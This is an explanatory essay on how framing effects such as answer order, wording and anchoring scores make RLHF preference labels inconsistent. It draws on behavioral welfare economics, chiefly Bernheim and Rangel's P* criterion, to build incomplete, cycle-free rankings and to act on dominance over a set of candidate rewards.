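# Learning preferences from choices that depend on framing, and acting when the resulting ranking is incomplete

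## Learning rewards from choices that depend on presentation

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. Its best-known use is training AI chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many such judgments to train the chatbot towards the kind of answer people picked.

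A framing effect occurs when a difference in presentation changes a judgment while the facts stay the same. *Framing Matters* (2026) takes this definition from psychology and applies it to language models as well. In the textbook case, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list this effect among the reasons to doubt that the judgments used in RLHF are stable preferences. A frame is a feature of the presentation, such as which of two answers comes first, that can change the choice but that the analyst does not treat as changing the value of the options. Distinguishing frames from real differences between options requires a separate test.

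A person may choose A over B in one frame and B over A in another. Standard RLHF fits a single scale of value to all the choices, so it averages over such conflicts. Behavioral welfare economics, which studies what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent, suggests relying only on comparisons that come out the same in every frame. The resulting ranking is incomplete and may not cover the options somebody has to choose between.

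### From comparisons to a trained model

Rewards are learned from pairwise comparisons, which developers collect because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of answers from several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the training record holds the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

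A reward model turns these records into a scale. It is a function, fitted to comparisons, that gives each answer a number meant to reflect how good it is. In practice developers often take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers to the choices they need an assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

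$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B), the difference between the two answers' rewards. The chance of choosing A is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only the differences between rewards, because adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions the same.

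In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) trace the Bradley-Terry formula to models of discrete choice, which researchers first used to study how people tell stimuli apart and how they choose between means of city transport. These models start with a person whose preferences are complete (of any two options, the person prefers one) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Real people do not choose the same way every time, so the models add a random error to each option's reward and assume the person picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The models therefore attribute all inconsistency to the error and treat the underlying reward as fixed.

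The last stage trains the policy, which is the rule that assigns a probability to each answer the chatbot might give. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this produces a chatbot that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective for a policy π as

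$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where x is the question, y the answer, and KL a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr). Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e raised to β times the reward gap. With a large β even a small gap moves a lot of probability, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

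### One pair of answers under two frames

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B, with A appearing first in frame 1 and second in frame 2. They choose A 90% of the time under frame 1 and 20% under frame 2. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to each frame separately gives a reward gap of 2.20 in favor of A under frame 1 and 1.39 in favor of B under frame 2.

An ordinary reward model receives the question and the answer but not the frame, so it can only fit the choices pooled across frames. If a share q of the labels comes from frame 1, A wins 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) of the time, and the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that figure. The last column of the table assumes that A and B are the only answers, that they start out equally likely, and that β is 5.

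| Labels from frame 1 | Labels from frame 2 | Pooled win rate of A | Fitted gap, r(A) − r(B) | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 83% | 1.59 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 10% | 90% | 27% | −0.99 | under 1% |

The annotators and their answers under each frame are the same in every row. Only the mix of frames differs, and the sign of the learned preference flips when the share of frame 1 falls below three sevenths, or about 43%. Collecting more labels at the same mix gives a more precise estimate of the pooled win rate but does not remove this dependence on the mix. The even mix produces a reward gap of 0.20, which matches neither frame's gap. It also differs from the average of the two gaps, 0.41, because pooling averages the probabilities rather than the rewards.

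A laboratory that shuffles the order of its answers gets the result in the middle row, and an even split between orders seems fair. Wording is harder to handle this way because nobody can list every way to phrase a question, and there is no natural weight to give each one. Wording also affects what a system learns. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) varied the question that asked people for their preferences. Under one model of how people choose, the reworded question led to near-optimal behavior more often than the original did. Under another, it helped with larger datasets but not with smaller ones.

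Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's labels but does not reach the reward model. Their main case is a difference between people. A college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from high-income students, and most of the feedback favors other content over information about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to provide less of that information. A frame also fits the definition, even with only one annotator, although their formal setup assumes that the order of the two options makes no difference. They prove that, with many answers, the fitted reward ranks each by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Each frame's weight in that average depends on how often it happened to appear during data collection. Some developers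 replace the split on each pair with the majority label before fitting the reward, which would turn the 55% win rate in the earlier example into a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues describe this practice as common.

Defenders of the standard model can reply that a person who chooses A in most contexts does have a weak preference for A, and that the model correctly captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for someone who picks A in, say, 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind on different occasions. They reject it when the choice varies with surface wording or order, which the model should not learn. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the related point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that framing effects are systematic departures from the best choice, which a model of noisy but rational choice does not account for. Averaging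 over many labels cancels out independent errors but not the effect of a frame that pushes every annotator the same way.

### Why economists have the same problem

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RLHF as an economics problem centered on whose preferences the system should follow. Even with a single person, framing raises the question of which option is better for them. Economists face this question whenever they judge whether a policy makes someone better off. They have traditionally inferred that x is better for a person than y if the person chooses x when y is also available.

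Inferring rewards from choices requires the choices to be consistent. An employee might stay in a pension plan when the employer enrolls everyone by default, but stay out when joining requires a form, even though both options are available each time. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calls this a choice reversal and notes that no measure of value that depends only on the options can account for it, since the measure would have to rank each option above the other. A reward model that scores only the question and the answer is such a measure.

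One response to inconsistent choices is to look for the true objective behind them. Bernheim thinks this is mostly hopeless, because too many objectives fit any pattern of choices. He imagines someone who splits a prize fairly with a partner purely to avoid guilt. That person might be happier if somebody else imposed a split in that person's favor, but no choice could reveal this, because choosing to have it imposed would also cause guilt. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises a similar worry about correcting human feedback for behavioral effects. Such corrections assume that "true" values lie beneath the feedback, and someone could abuse them to remove inconvenient feedback.

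Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel instead respect a person's choices where those choices agree. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they concede that this criterion, which they write P*, is "not universally discerning", and they accept that it will leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Unranked is different from equally good

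An incomplete ranking leaves some pairs unordered without declaring them equally good. A slight improvement to one option shows the difference. Suppose A and B are equally good, and an editor fixes a typo in A. The corrected version, A+, is a little better than A, so it must also be better than B. For the annotators whose choices reverse with the order, however, fixing the typo might raise A's win rate against B from 90% to 91% under frame 1 and from 20% to 21% under frame 2. They still favor A+ under frame 1 and B under frame 2, so A+ is better than A, but neither ranks above or below B.

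No single reward can represent a ranking that puts A+ above A but leaves both unranked against B. A reward gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. Scoring both A and A+ as tied with B gives all three the same score, which erases the improvement from A to A+. Treating an unranked pair as a tie therefore claims that the options are equally good, which the choices do not support. It also misleads whoever has to act, because it implies that a coin toss between them is harmless, when the toss may pick an option that is considerably worse by a standard nobody has ruled out.

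Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that annotators generally have to pick one of two answers and cannot report that they are unable to compare them. They consider a rational person with two competing standards, each of which favors a different option. When forced to choose, the person balances the standards slightly differently each time. In the resulting data, this person looks to the learning system like someone with a single standard who makes random errors.

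### Three steps and where they come from

The alternative to a single fitted reward proceeds as follows.

1. **Keep the agreed comparisons.** A comparison is agreed if the same option wins under every admissible frame tried, where an admissible frame is one whose choices the analyst accepts as evidence about the chooser's welfare. If the winner changes, the comparison is disputed. In the example A against B is disputed, so its labels drop out of the training data whatever the mix of frames was.
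2. **Represent the reward as a set.** The candidate reward set contains every reward function that the evidence and assumptions do not rule out. Unless other comparisons settle the matter, it will include some rewards that put A higher and some that put B higher.
3. **Act on dominance.** One option dominates another if it is better under every reward in the set. If a third answer, C, dominates both A and B, the system can give C and never needs to settle the dispute between the other two. If A and B are all there is, neither dominates, and the choice between them has to rest on something else.

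These steps come largely from separate literatures, and no published system appears to combine all three. The consistency check comes from survey research and psychology. Ghafouri and colleagues apply it to RLHF by treating stability across equivalent wordings as one mark of a genuine preference, but they leave open whether filtering labels this way produces better reward models. The set of possible rewards comes from work on reward learning. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of feedback as a constraint and keep every reward that satisfies all of them. They then choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set, a rule that can pick between A and B where dominance would not. Benavoli and colleagues come closest to combining all three steps. They use several utilities at once, compare options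 by dominance, and let the machine hand the decision back to a person, but they do not consider frames.

These approaches can't simply be combined, because they rest on different assumptions about what choices are evidence of. Lazzati and Metelli assume that one true reward exists and lies somewhere in the set, and their worst-case guarantee depends on that assumption. Bernheim considers it an advantage of the economic approach that it still works if the person has no true preferences.

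## Telling a frame from a difference between the options

Keeping only the comparisons that agree in every frame requires a list of frames, and the choices alone don't show what belongs on it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter but the reverse in summer. An annotator who always picks whichever answer comes first also reverses their choice when the answers are swapped. Only the annotator's reversal looks like a framing effect, because the season changes how good the items are, while order doesn't affect the quality of the answers. Economists have tried to turn that intuition into a definition and a test.

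### Menus, conditions and frames

Bernheim and Rangel describe each occasion of choice as a pair, which they call a generalized choice situation:

$$G = (X, d)$$

X is the menu, meaning the options open to the person given the information available about them. The second element, d, is an ancillary condition, which is their term for a frame. Examples include the time of the choice and the labeling of one option as the status quo. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. For the annotator who always takes the first answer,

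$$C(\{A,B\},\ A\text{ first}) = \{A\}, \qquad C(\{A,B\},\ B\text{ first}) = \{B\}$$

The menu is the same and only d differs, so the two choices conflict.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar notation, *(A, f)*, in which A is a set of alternatives and f is a frame. They count information as a frame if it is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives", like the order of candidates on a ballot. They also warn that the notation can represent things that are not frames. For example, a matchmaker who picks a husband from the set A for a woman f will choose differently for different women, but f is not a frame because each pairing is a different outcome. Preference data have the same structure, since annotators match an answer to a user's question. The question is therefore part of the option's description, even though an analyst could write it as f.

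Goldin and Reck state the requirement as an explicit assumption called frame separability. Let D be the frame (0 or 1), Y_i(D) what person i chooses in that frame, and Y*_i the option person i prefers. The choices Y_i(0) and Y_i(1) may differ, but Y*_i must not depend on D. The season fails this condition. A default can satisfy it even if rejecting the default takes mental effort, as long as the effort does not change which option the person would rather end up with, so frame separability does not require anyone to be irrational.

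Nobody observes Y*_i, so choices alone cannot confirm the assumption. An analyst can explain away any reversal by describing the options more finely. If "A when it comes first" and "A when it comes second" are different options, the annotator who always picks the first answer is consistent. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, conclude that analysts need evidence other than choices to justify where they draw the line between frames and options. But if every feature of the occasion is part of the option, each option exists on only one occasion, and a choice made there offers little guidance for any other.

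### The delegation test

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A condition that concerns only the experience of an option would stay the same, but a condition of the act of choosing would change, because it refers to the chooser. For example, a car's color is part of the option, because a red car is red whoever picks it. A planner who has to give someone either a red car or a green one can therefore sensibly ask which the person would choose.

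Their main example of such a condition is the time of choice. Suppose a person chooses x over y at time t, when the payoffs arrive, but y over x one period earlier. The conflict disappears if the options are defined as "x chosen by the individual at time t", "x chosen by the individual at time t − 1" and so on. But a planner can provide only "x chosen by the planner" or "y chosen by the planner", and the individual has never faced that pair. To get any guidance from the individual's choices, the planner has to treat x and y as the options and the time of choice as an ancillary condition, and accept that the guidance conflicts.

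The same feature can be part of the frame or part of the outcome, depending on when it applies. Bernheim describes Norman, who orders lunch for a meeting a week away and chooses differently at 1 p.m., when he has just eaten, than at 4 p.m., when he is hungry. His hunger while ordering is part of the frame, but hunger at the meal is part of the outcome because it affects how much he enjoys the food, whoever ordered it.

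The test suits chatbots because training one is a kind of delegation. An annotator compares two answers, and the chatbot later picks an answer for a user who normally sees no alternative. The content, length and tone of the answer reach that user, but the order of the pair and the annotator's deadline and instructions do not.

However, people can care about the act of choosing itself. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, argue against Bernheim and Rangel that frames matter for welfare. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, measured one such effect in an online experiment on dividing money with a partner. They asked participants what emotions they expected from each division, used participants' choices to estimate how much those emotions mattered to them, and converted the results into dollars. Participants were better off with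 the same division when a computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, and the gap was larger for less equal divisions. Their own choices therefore overstated how much they wanted an equal split, sometimes by enough to reverse the ranking.

An annotator might likewise pick a cautious refusal to avoid feeling responsible for a risky answer, but the user who gets the refusal would not share the annotator's relief. The delegation test correctly classifies responsibility as a condition of choice, but comparing frames would not reveal its effect, because the annotator feels responsible in every presentation. Bernheim does not claim that people never care about choosing, but he calls that assumption the "least problematic route" to a usable method. He also suggests using evidence about how a condition affects choice (if it works by confusing people, it is a frame) and what people report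 caring about.

### Sorting the features of preference data

| Feature | Does it reach the user? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | No | Frame |
| Equivalent wordings of the annotator's question | No | Frame |
| Wordings that ask for a different judgment | No | Not a frame: a change of criterion |
| Length and format of an answer | Yes | Part of the option, but length can also affect how much annotators read |
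| Picking a winner or scoring each answer | No | Frame, if the criterion is the same |
| An earlier score shown to the judge | No | Frame if arbitrary, contested if informative |
| Time of the judgment | No | Frame, unless the facts or the available information have changed |
| An annotator's own reading of "helpful" | No | Not a frame: a difference in criterion |

Order is the easiest frame to tell from a difference between the options, because swapping two answers doesn't change their wording. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of AI systems that evaluate text, describes position bias as common in both AI judges and people. A possible explanation comes from one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, in which a chooser goes down a list and takes the first option above some threshold of quality. Order then determines the choice whenever both answers are above the threshold.

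Changes in wording are harder to classify. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested language models on arithmetic problems with different comparative phrasing. Logically equivalent versions of a problem have the same correct answer, so if a model's answer changes between them, at least one of its answers is wrong. Questions put to annotators are rarely guaranteed to be equivalent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists several that look interchangeable: which answer best fits company policy, whether most people would find an answer offensive, and whether the system should be unable to produce it. An annotator can consistently believe that a joke would offend most people, that company policy permits it, and that the system should be free to tell it. Coyne attributes this to the different roles the questions give annotators, who may be applying the designers' views, supplying evidence,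 or exercising their own authority.

The experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also varied the standard that its question encouraged people to use. In one version, the standard was the reward a stretch of behavior collects, and in another it was how far the behavior falls short of the best available. These standards can rank the same pair of behaviors differently, so a reversal between the two versions isn't necessarily a framing effect.

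Whether rewording a user's question counts as a frame depends on the purpose. *FramingQA* (2026) kept the factual evidence fixed and varied whether a question named the correct answer or a wrong one, and models gave inconsistent responses about the same fact. The wording is a frame if the aim is to find out which answer a model treats as true, but not if annotators are comparing answers. A good answer to a question with a false premise corrects the premise, and that correction would be out of place after a neutral question.

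By the delegation test, length and format are parts of the option, and people do have preferences about both. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined samples of disagreements between annotators in two datasets. Verbosity played a role in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and format in 20% and 32%. In one case the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. The user would have to read the long answer no matter who picked it. But length also affects how much of an answer the annotator takes in, which is a condition of choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tend to skip the last part of answers, especially of those they reject. Skipping was not associated with more disagreement in that dataset, although it could still cause annotators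 to miss relevant information.

Methods of rating often differ in more than one way. MultiPref annotators said which answer they preferred, while HelpSteer2 annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic finding that people may choose A over B directly and yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. This reversal is a framing effect if people use the same criterion both times. If the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 methods ranked the same two answers differently, the cause could instead be that one asks about preference and the other about helpfulness.

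An earlier score shown to an AI judge is a frame if it is arbitrary. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies the effect of such scores, describes an experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the UN. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel gave them no information about the UN, but a score from a competent earlier reviewer gives a judge some information about the answer, and the judge may reasonably take it into account.

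The time of judgment raises a similar problem. If an annotator changes a verdict a month later without any new information, the choice has reversed across frames. But when an annotator accepts "Jacob Zuma" as South Africa's president in 2017 and rejects it in 2019, the menu has changed as well as the date, because Zuma left office in 2018 and Bernheim and Rangel's menu depends on the information available.

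Annotators can interpret the word "helpful" differently even when the presentation stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Someone who always reads it as "informative" can give the same verdict in both orders, under every layout and a month later, and so pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the developers had in mind. Detecting this takes other methods, such as asking annotators how they understood the criterion, or testing whether groups that otherwise judge alike respond differently to one item. If annotators want different things, a developer might personalize the chatbot, but if they read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

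### Which frames count as evidence

Even after the analyst has identified the frames, choices made under some of them may deserve no weight. Bernheim and Rangel use the term "welfare-relevant domain" for the situations whose choices they accept as guidance, and the frames in that domain are called admissible. Excluding a frame discards the choices made under it, whereas treating a condition as part of the option keeps all the choices but assigns them to different options.

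Bernheim and Taubinsky would exclude a situation in which the person misperceives the menu. Suppose someone chooses x when she hears both options described aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. They call a choice a mistake if the person chooses differently in some other situation, and misunderstood the options in the first situation but not in the other. A reversal alone is not enough, since both choices may express legitimate judgments, and a misunderstanding alone is not enough because people can choose well for bad reasons.

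For preference data, this rule supports excluding a rushed condition if annotators fail questions about the end of an answer, pass them when given more time, and then change their choice. It does not support excluding one order of the answers unless annotators understand the answers better in the other order. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which decisions vary with the weather, and they know of no objective ground for saying that rain biases people and sunshine does not. In doubtful cases, Bernheim and Rangel would treat a situation as provisionally suspect and check whether the conclusions change when they put it back. This check matters because excluding situations can make the ranking more complete but never less, which gives analysts a reason to exclude too many.

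### Two ways to draw the line wrongly

Treating a real difference between options as a frame discards valid comparisons. Suppose annotators compare recommendations A and B. Regardless of which is shown first, they choose A when both are brief and B when both come with a full explanation. If length is part of the option, there are four options and two consistent comparisons: brief A over brief B, and full B over full A. An analyst who treats length as a frame has only two options, A and B, and discards both comparisons because they conflict. The reward model then can't learn which recommendation is better at either length, however many labels the developer collects.

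Overlooking a frame makes agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose an AI judge picks A over B in both orders, so the analyst records the comparison as agreed. But both times, the judge's instructions included an arbitrary earlier score that favored A. When the score favors B, the judge picks B in both orders. The pair is therefore disputed, and swapping the order alone would never have revealed this. Wrongly treating a real difference as a frame at least produces disputed pairs that the analyst can investigate, whereas nothing in the data marks a comparison that only appears to be agreed.

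The framing that caused problems before is only a partial guide to what to vary next. *DeFrame* (2026) compared language models' social biases under positive and negative framings and found that the more harmful framing depended on the task. Models were generally more vulnerable to negative framing on BBQ, a test of bias in question answering, and to positive framing on a set of questions that models should decline to answer.

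## Ranking options by choices that never reverse

After deciding which frames count as evidence, the analyst still has to derive a ranking from the choices made under them. Bernheim and Rangel's P* ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. It leaves some pairs unranked, but its rankings can't form a cycle if they are based on choices from larger menus as well as from pairs. The preference data described so far contain only choices from pairs, so cycles are possible.

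### Two definitions

Let 𝒢 be the welfare-relevant domain, and let C(X, d) again be the options the person is willing to choose from menu X under frame d. Bernheim and Rangel define their strict relation as

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \in \mathcal{G} \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

and a weaker one, which they write R′, as

$$x\,R'\,y \iff \big[\,y \in C(X,d) \Rightarrow x \in C(X,d)\,\big] \text{ for every } (X,d) \in \mathcal{G} \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

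P* means "better than" and R′ means "no worse than". For two different options, they differ only if a person is willing to choose more than one option in some situation. Suppose an annotator would accept either A or B under frame 1 but only A under frame 2. Then A R′ B holds because A is acceptable whenever B is, but A P* B fails because the annotator is willing to choose B under frame 1.

Both definitions cover every menu in the domain and every frame. A ranks above B under P* only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the menu or admissible frame. The person may choose a third option from a larger menu, but a single choice of B when A is available rules out this ranking, even if the person always chooses A when the two appear alone.

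### Why P* has no cycles

If x ranks above y, y above z and z above x, the ranking can't help a planner choose among the three, because each has another ranked above it. P* never contains such a cycle if every finite menu occurs in the domain under at least one frame and if the person always chooses something.

To prove that P* has no cycles, suppose that x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on up to x_N, and that x_N P* x₁. The person does not choose x₂ from the menu {x₁, …, x_N}, because x₁ is available. They do not choose x₃, because x₂ is available, and the same reasoning eliminates every option up to x_N. It also eliminates x₁, because x_N is available. The person therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the second assumption.

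Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 1 extends this to chains that mix the two relations. If x₁ R′ x₂ R′ … R′ x_N, and at least one step also holds under P*, then x_N R′ x₁ cannot hold. The proof first eliminates the loser of the P* step. By the definition of R′, the person would choose the next option in the chain only if they were also willing to choose the one just eliminated, so the next option is eliminated too, and this continues around the chain until none is left. A planner who relies on these relations therefore can't become a "money pump", someone who pays for a series of apparent improvements and ends up with the option they started with.

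The P* step is essential because R′ can produce cycles. Suppose a person picks a over b, b over c and c over a in pairs, but is willing to choose any of the three when all are available. Then a R′ b, b R′ c and c R′ a. None of these rankings holds under P*, because the person is willing to choose each option when the other two are available.

### What a more complete ranking would cost

Bernheim and Rangel call an option a welfare optimum of a menu if nothing else on the menu ranks above it under P*. Any option the person chooses from a menu under at least one admissible frame is an optimum of that menu.

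Their Theorem 2 shows that P* is the most complete ranking that never overrules a choice. Suppose another ranking, Q, puts x above y and P* does not. Then there is a menu containing both from which the person chooses y. Q implies that x would have been better, so it overrules that choice. A ranking that never overrules a choice can therefore put x above y only if P* does too.

If the ranking never overrules any of a person's choices, an option can be an optimum of a menu from which the person never chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel adapt an example from an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing is an optimum of the large menu because the shopper chooses it there. Strawberry is also an optimum, because the shopper picks it over each of the alternatives when the decision is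 simpler. We cannot tell from the choices alone which is better for the shopper.

One way to rank more pairs is to favor the option people choose more often, which Bernheim and Rangel call a preponderance criterion. They object that counting the possible frames may give a different answer from counting how often people encounter each one. They also note that a rare frame may be the best one, for instance if it is the only one people understand.

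Noisy labels make it hard to avoid using frequencies entirely. If each label counted as a choice, P* would rank almost no pairs of answers. A developer can instead treat the answer that wins most of the labels under a frame as the choice under that frame, and rank one answer above another only if it wins under every frame. This applies the preponderance criterion within each frame but not across frames.

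Showing annotators their two conflicting verdicts and asking which they stand by doesn't settle the conflict by itself. Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice between choices is just one more choice situation. Adding it to the domain can't add rankings to P*. To gain a ranking, the analyst must also discard the verdict the annotator rejected, which means deciding that the later judgment has more authority than the earlier one. Asking annotators to confirm that decision would raise the same question about the confirmation.

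### When P* amounts to unanimity

Now suppose that each frame d has its own utility function u_d, that the person maximizes it on every menu, and that every menu occurs under every frame. Theorem 3 states that in this case

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff u_d(x) > u_d(y) \text{ for every frame } d$$

If x has the higher utility under every frame, the person never chooses y when x is available. Conversely, the menu {x, y} occurs under every frame, so if the person never chooses y from it, x must have the higher utility under every frame. The frames act like separate "selves", and P* ranks x above y when x has the higher utility for all of them. Dominance over a set of candidate rewards has the same form. The result does not require that a person really contains several selves.

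The conditions can fail even when behavior follows a simple rule. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser who can consider only a limited number of options, and that number is the frame. Suppose this person always looks at x first, then y, then z, but likes z best and x least. If they can consider two options, they choose y from {x, y, z}, because they never get to z, but they choose z from {y, z}. The frame is the same both times, so no single utility function fits both choices. P* still applies, and it leaves y and z unranked.

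### Weaker framing effects leave fewer pairs unranked

Bernheim and Rangel use Theorem 3 to analyze what the psychologists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec call coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant anchor, such as an arbitrary number, shifts a person's choices, but the choices made under any one anchor are consistent. In Bernheim and Rangel's version a person chooses amounts y and z of two goods to maximize

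$$U(y, z \mid d) = u(y) + d\,v(z), \qquad d_L \le d \le d_H$$

The anchor sets d, the weight on the second good. Take two bundles, A with more of the first good and B with more of the second. Let Δu be A's advantage in u, and Δv be B's advantage in v. The person chooses B when d is greater than Δu/Δv. They therefore choose B under every anchor if this ratio is below d_L, and A under every anchor if it is above d_H. The comparison is disputed only if the ratio falls between d_L and d_H, so a narrower range of weights leaves fewer disputed pairs.

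For example, if u and v are both logarithms, the person spends a share d/(1 + d) of their budget on the second good, whatever the prices.

| Range of the weight d | Share spent on the second good at the lowest d | Share at the highest d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 2.00 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.80 to 1.25 | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 48.7% | 51.2% |

Every split between the two shares is a welfare optimum, because the person would choose it under some anchor. With the strongest anchors in the table, P* narrows the choice only to spending between a third and two thirds of the budget on the second good. With the weakest, the optima span 2.5 percentage points. Bernheim treats prices the same way. If the amount a person would accept for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on the frame, the analyst concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

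The order of two answers can have a similar effect. Suppose coming first adds a fixed bonus to an answer's reward. In the earlier example, A's reward was 2.20 higher than B's when A came first and 1.39 lower when A came second, so the bonus is 1.79 and, without it, A's reward is 0.41 higher. If the majority's pick counts as the choice, every pair whose gap without the bonus is smaller than 1.79 is disputed. Halving the bonus would settle the pairs with gaps between 0.90 and 1.79, but A and B would still be disputed.

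Bernheim and Rangel prove in general that as a person's choices approach those of someone who maximizes a single utility function, the options that P* ranks above any given option approach those with higher utility, and the options it ranks below approach those with lower utility. An analyst can therefore ignore small framing effects without much error. Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may be extremely coarse when the conflicts between choices are severe.

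### What pairs alone leave out

Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1 has three options and only one frame, so every difficulty in it comes from the menus.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

With all four choices known, a P* b and b P* c, because the person never picks b when a is available, or c when b is available. But a and c are unranked, since the person picks c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. P* has no cycle, but it isn't transitive, because transitivity would require a P* c. Option a is the only optimum of the full menu.

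Without the last row, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each option now has another above it, so the full menu has no optimum. The proof that P* has no cycles no longer applies, because it relies on a choice from the menu that contains the whole cycle.

Another filter ranks x above y if the person picks x from {x, y} under every frame, which is the relation that Salant and Rubinstein use. This relation includes every ranking in P*, because P* requires x to win the pair and also requires that the person never choose y from a larger menu containing x. It may also include rankings that P* excludes because of a choice from a larger menu. The comparisons on which all frames agree can therefore form a cycle, even if each one is stable.

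A reward model can't represent such a cycle. If the data contain equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, all favoring a over b, b over c and c over a, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the model predicts an even split on pairs where the labels were unanimous. Training on that reward doesn't change the odds between the answers, even though the person in Example 1 would pick a if they saw all three.

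Cycles cannot occur when choices satisfy property α from Salant and Rubinstein's paper, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu under some frame is also chosen, under some frame, from every smaller menu that contains it. If there were a cycle, the person would still have to choose something from the menu of all its members. By α, they would also choose that option, under some frame, over the member that always beats it, which is a contradiction. Property α holds whenever each frame has its own fixed ranking of the options, so a cycle among one person's agreed comparisons means that at least one frame has no such ranking. Salant and Rubinstein instead attribute the absence of cycles to a property they call γ-extended, which requires that if a person chooses x from each of two menus, they also choose x, under some frame, from the two menus combined. That property is not sufficient,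 because Example 1 satisfies it and still has a cycle.

Pooling several annotators' choices can produce cycles even if each annotator has a fixed ranking and framing has no effect. Suppose one annotator ranks the answers a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, regardless of the order in which the answers appear. Bernheim and Rangel define P* for one person's choices, and the guarantee that it has no cycles doesn't extend to majority preferences.

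Computing P* in full would require a lot of data. Ten answers form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more, and each menu needs labels under every frame. Breaking a cycle requires much less data. If one person's agreed comparisons form a cycle, the developer can offer that person all the answers in it at once, under any admissible frame. Whichever answer they choose, an answer ranked above it was also available, so the choice rules out at least one of the rankings.

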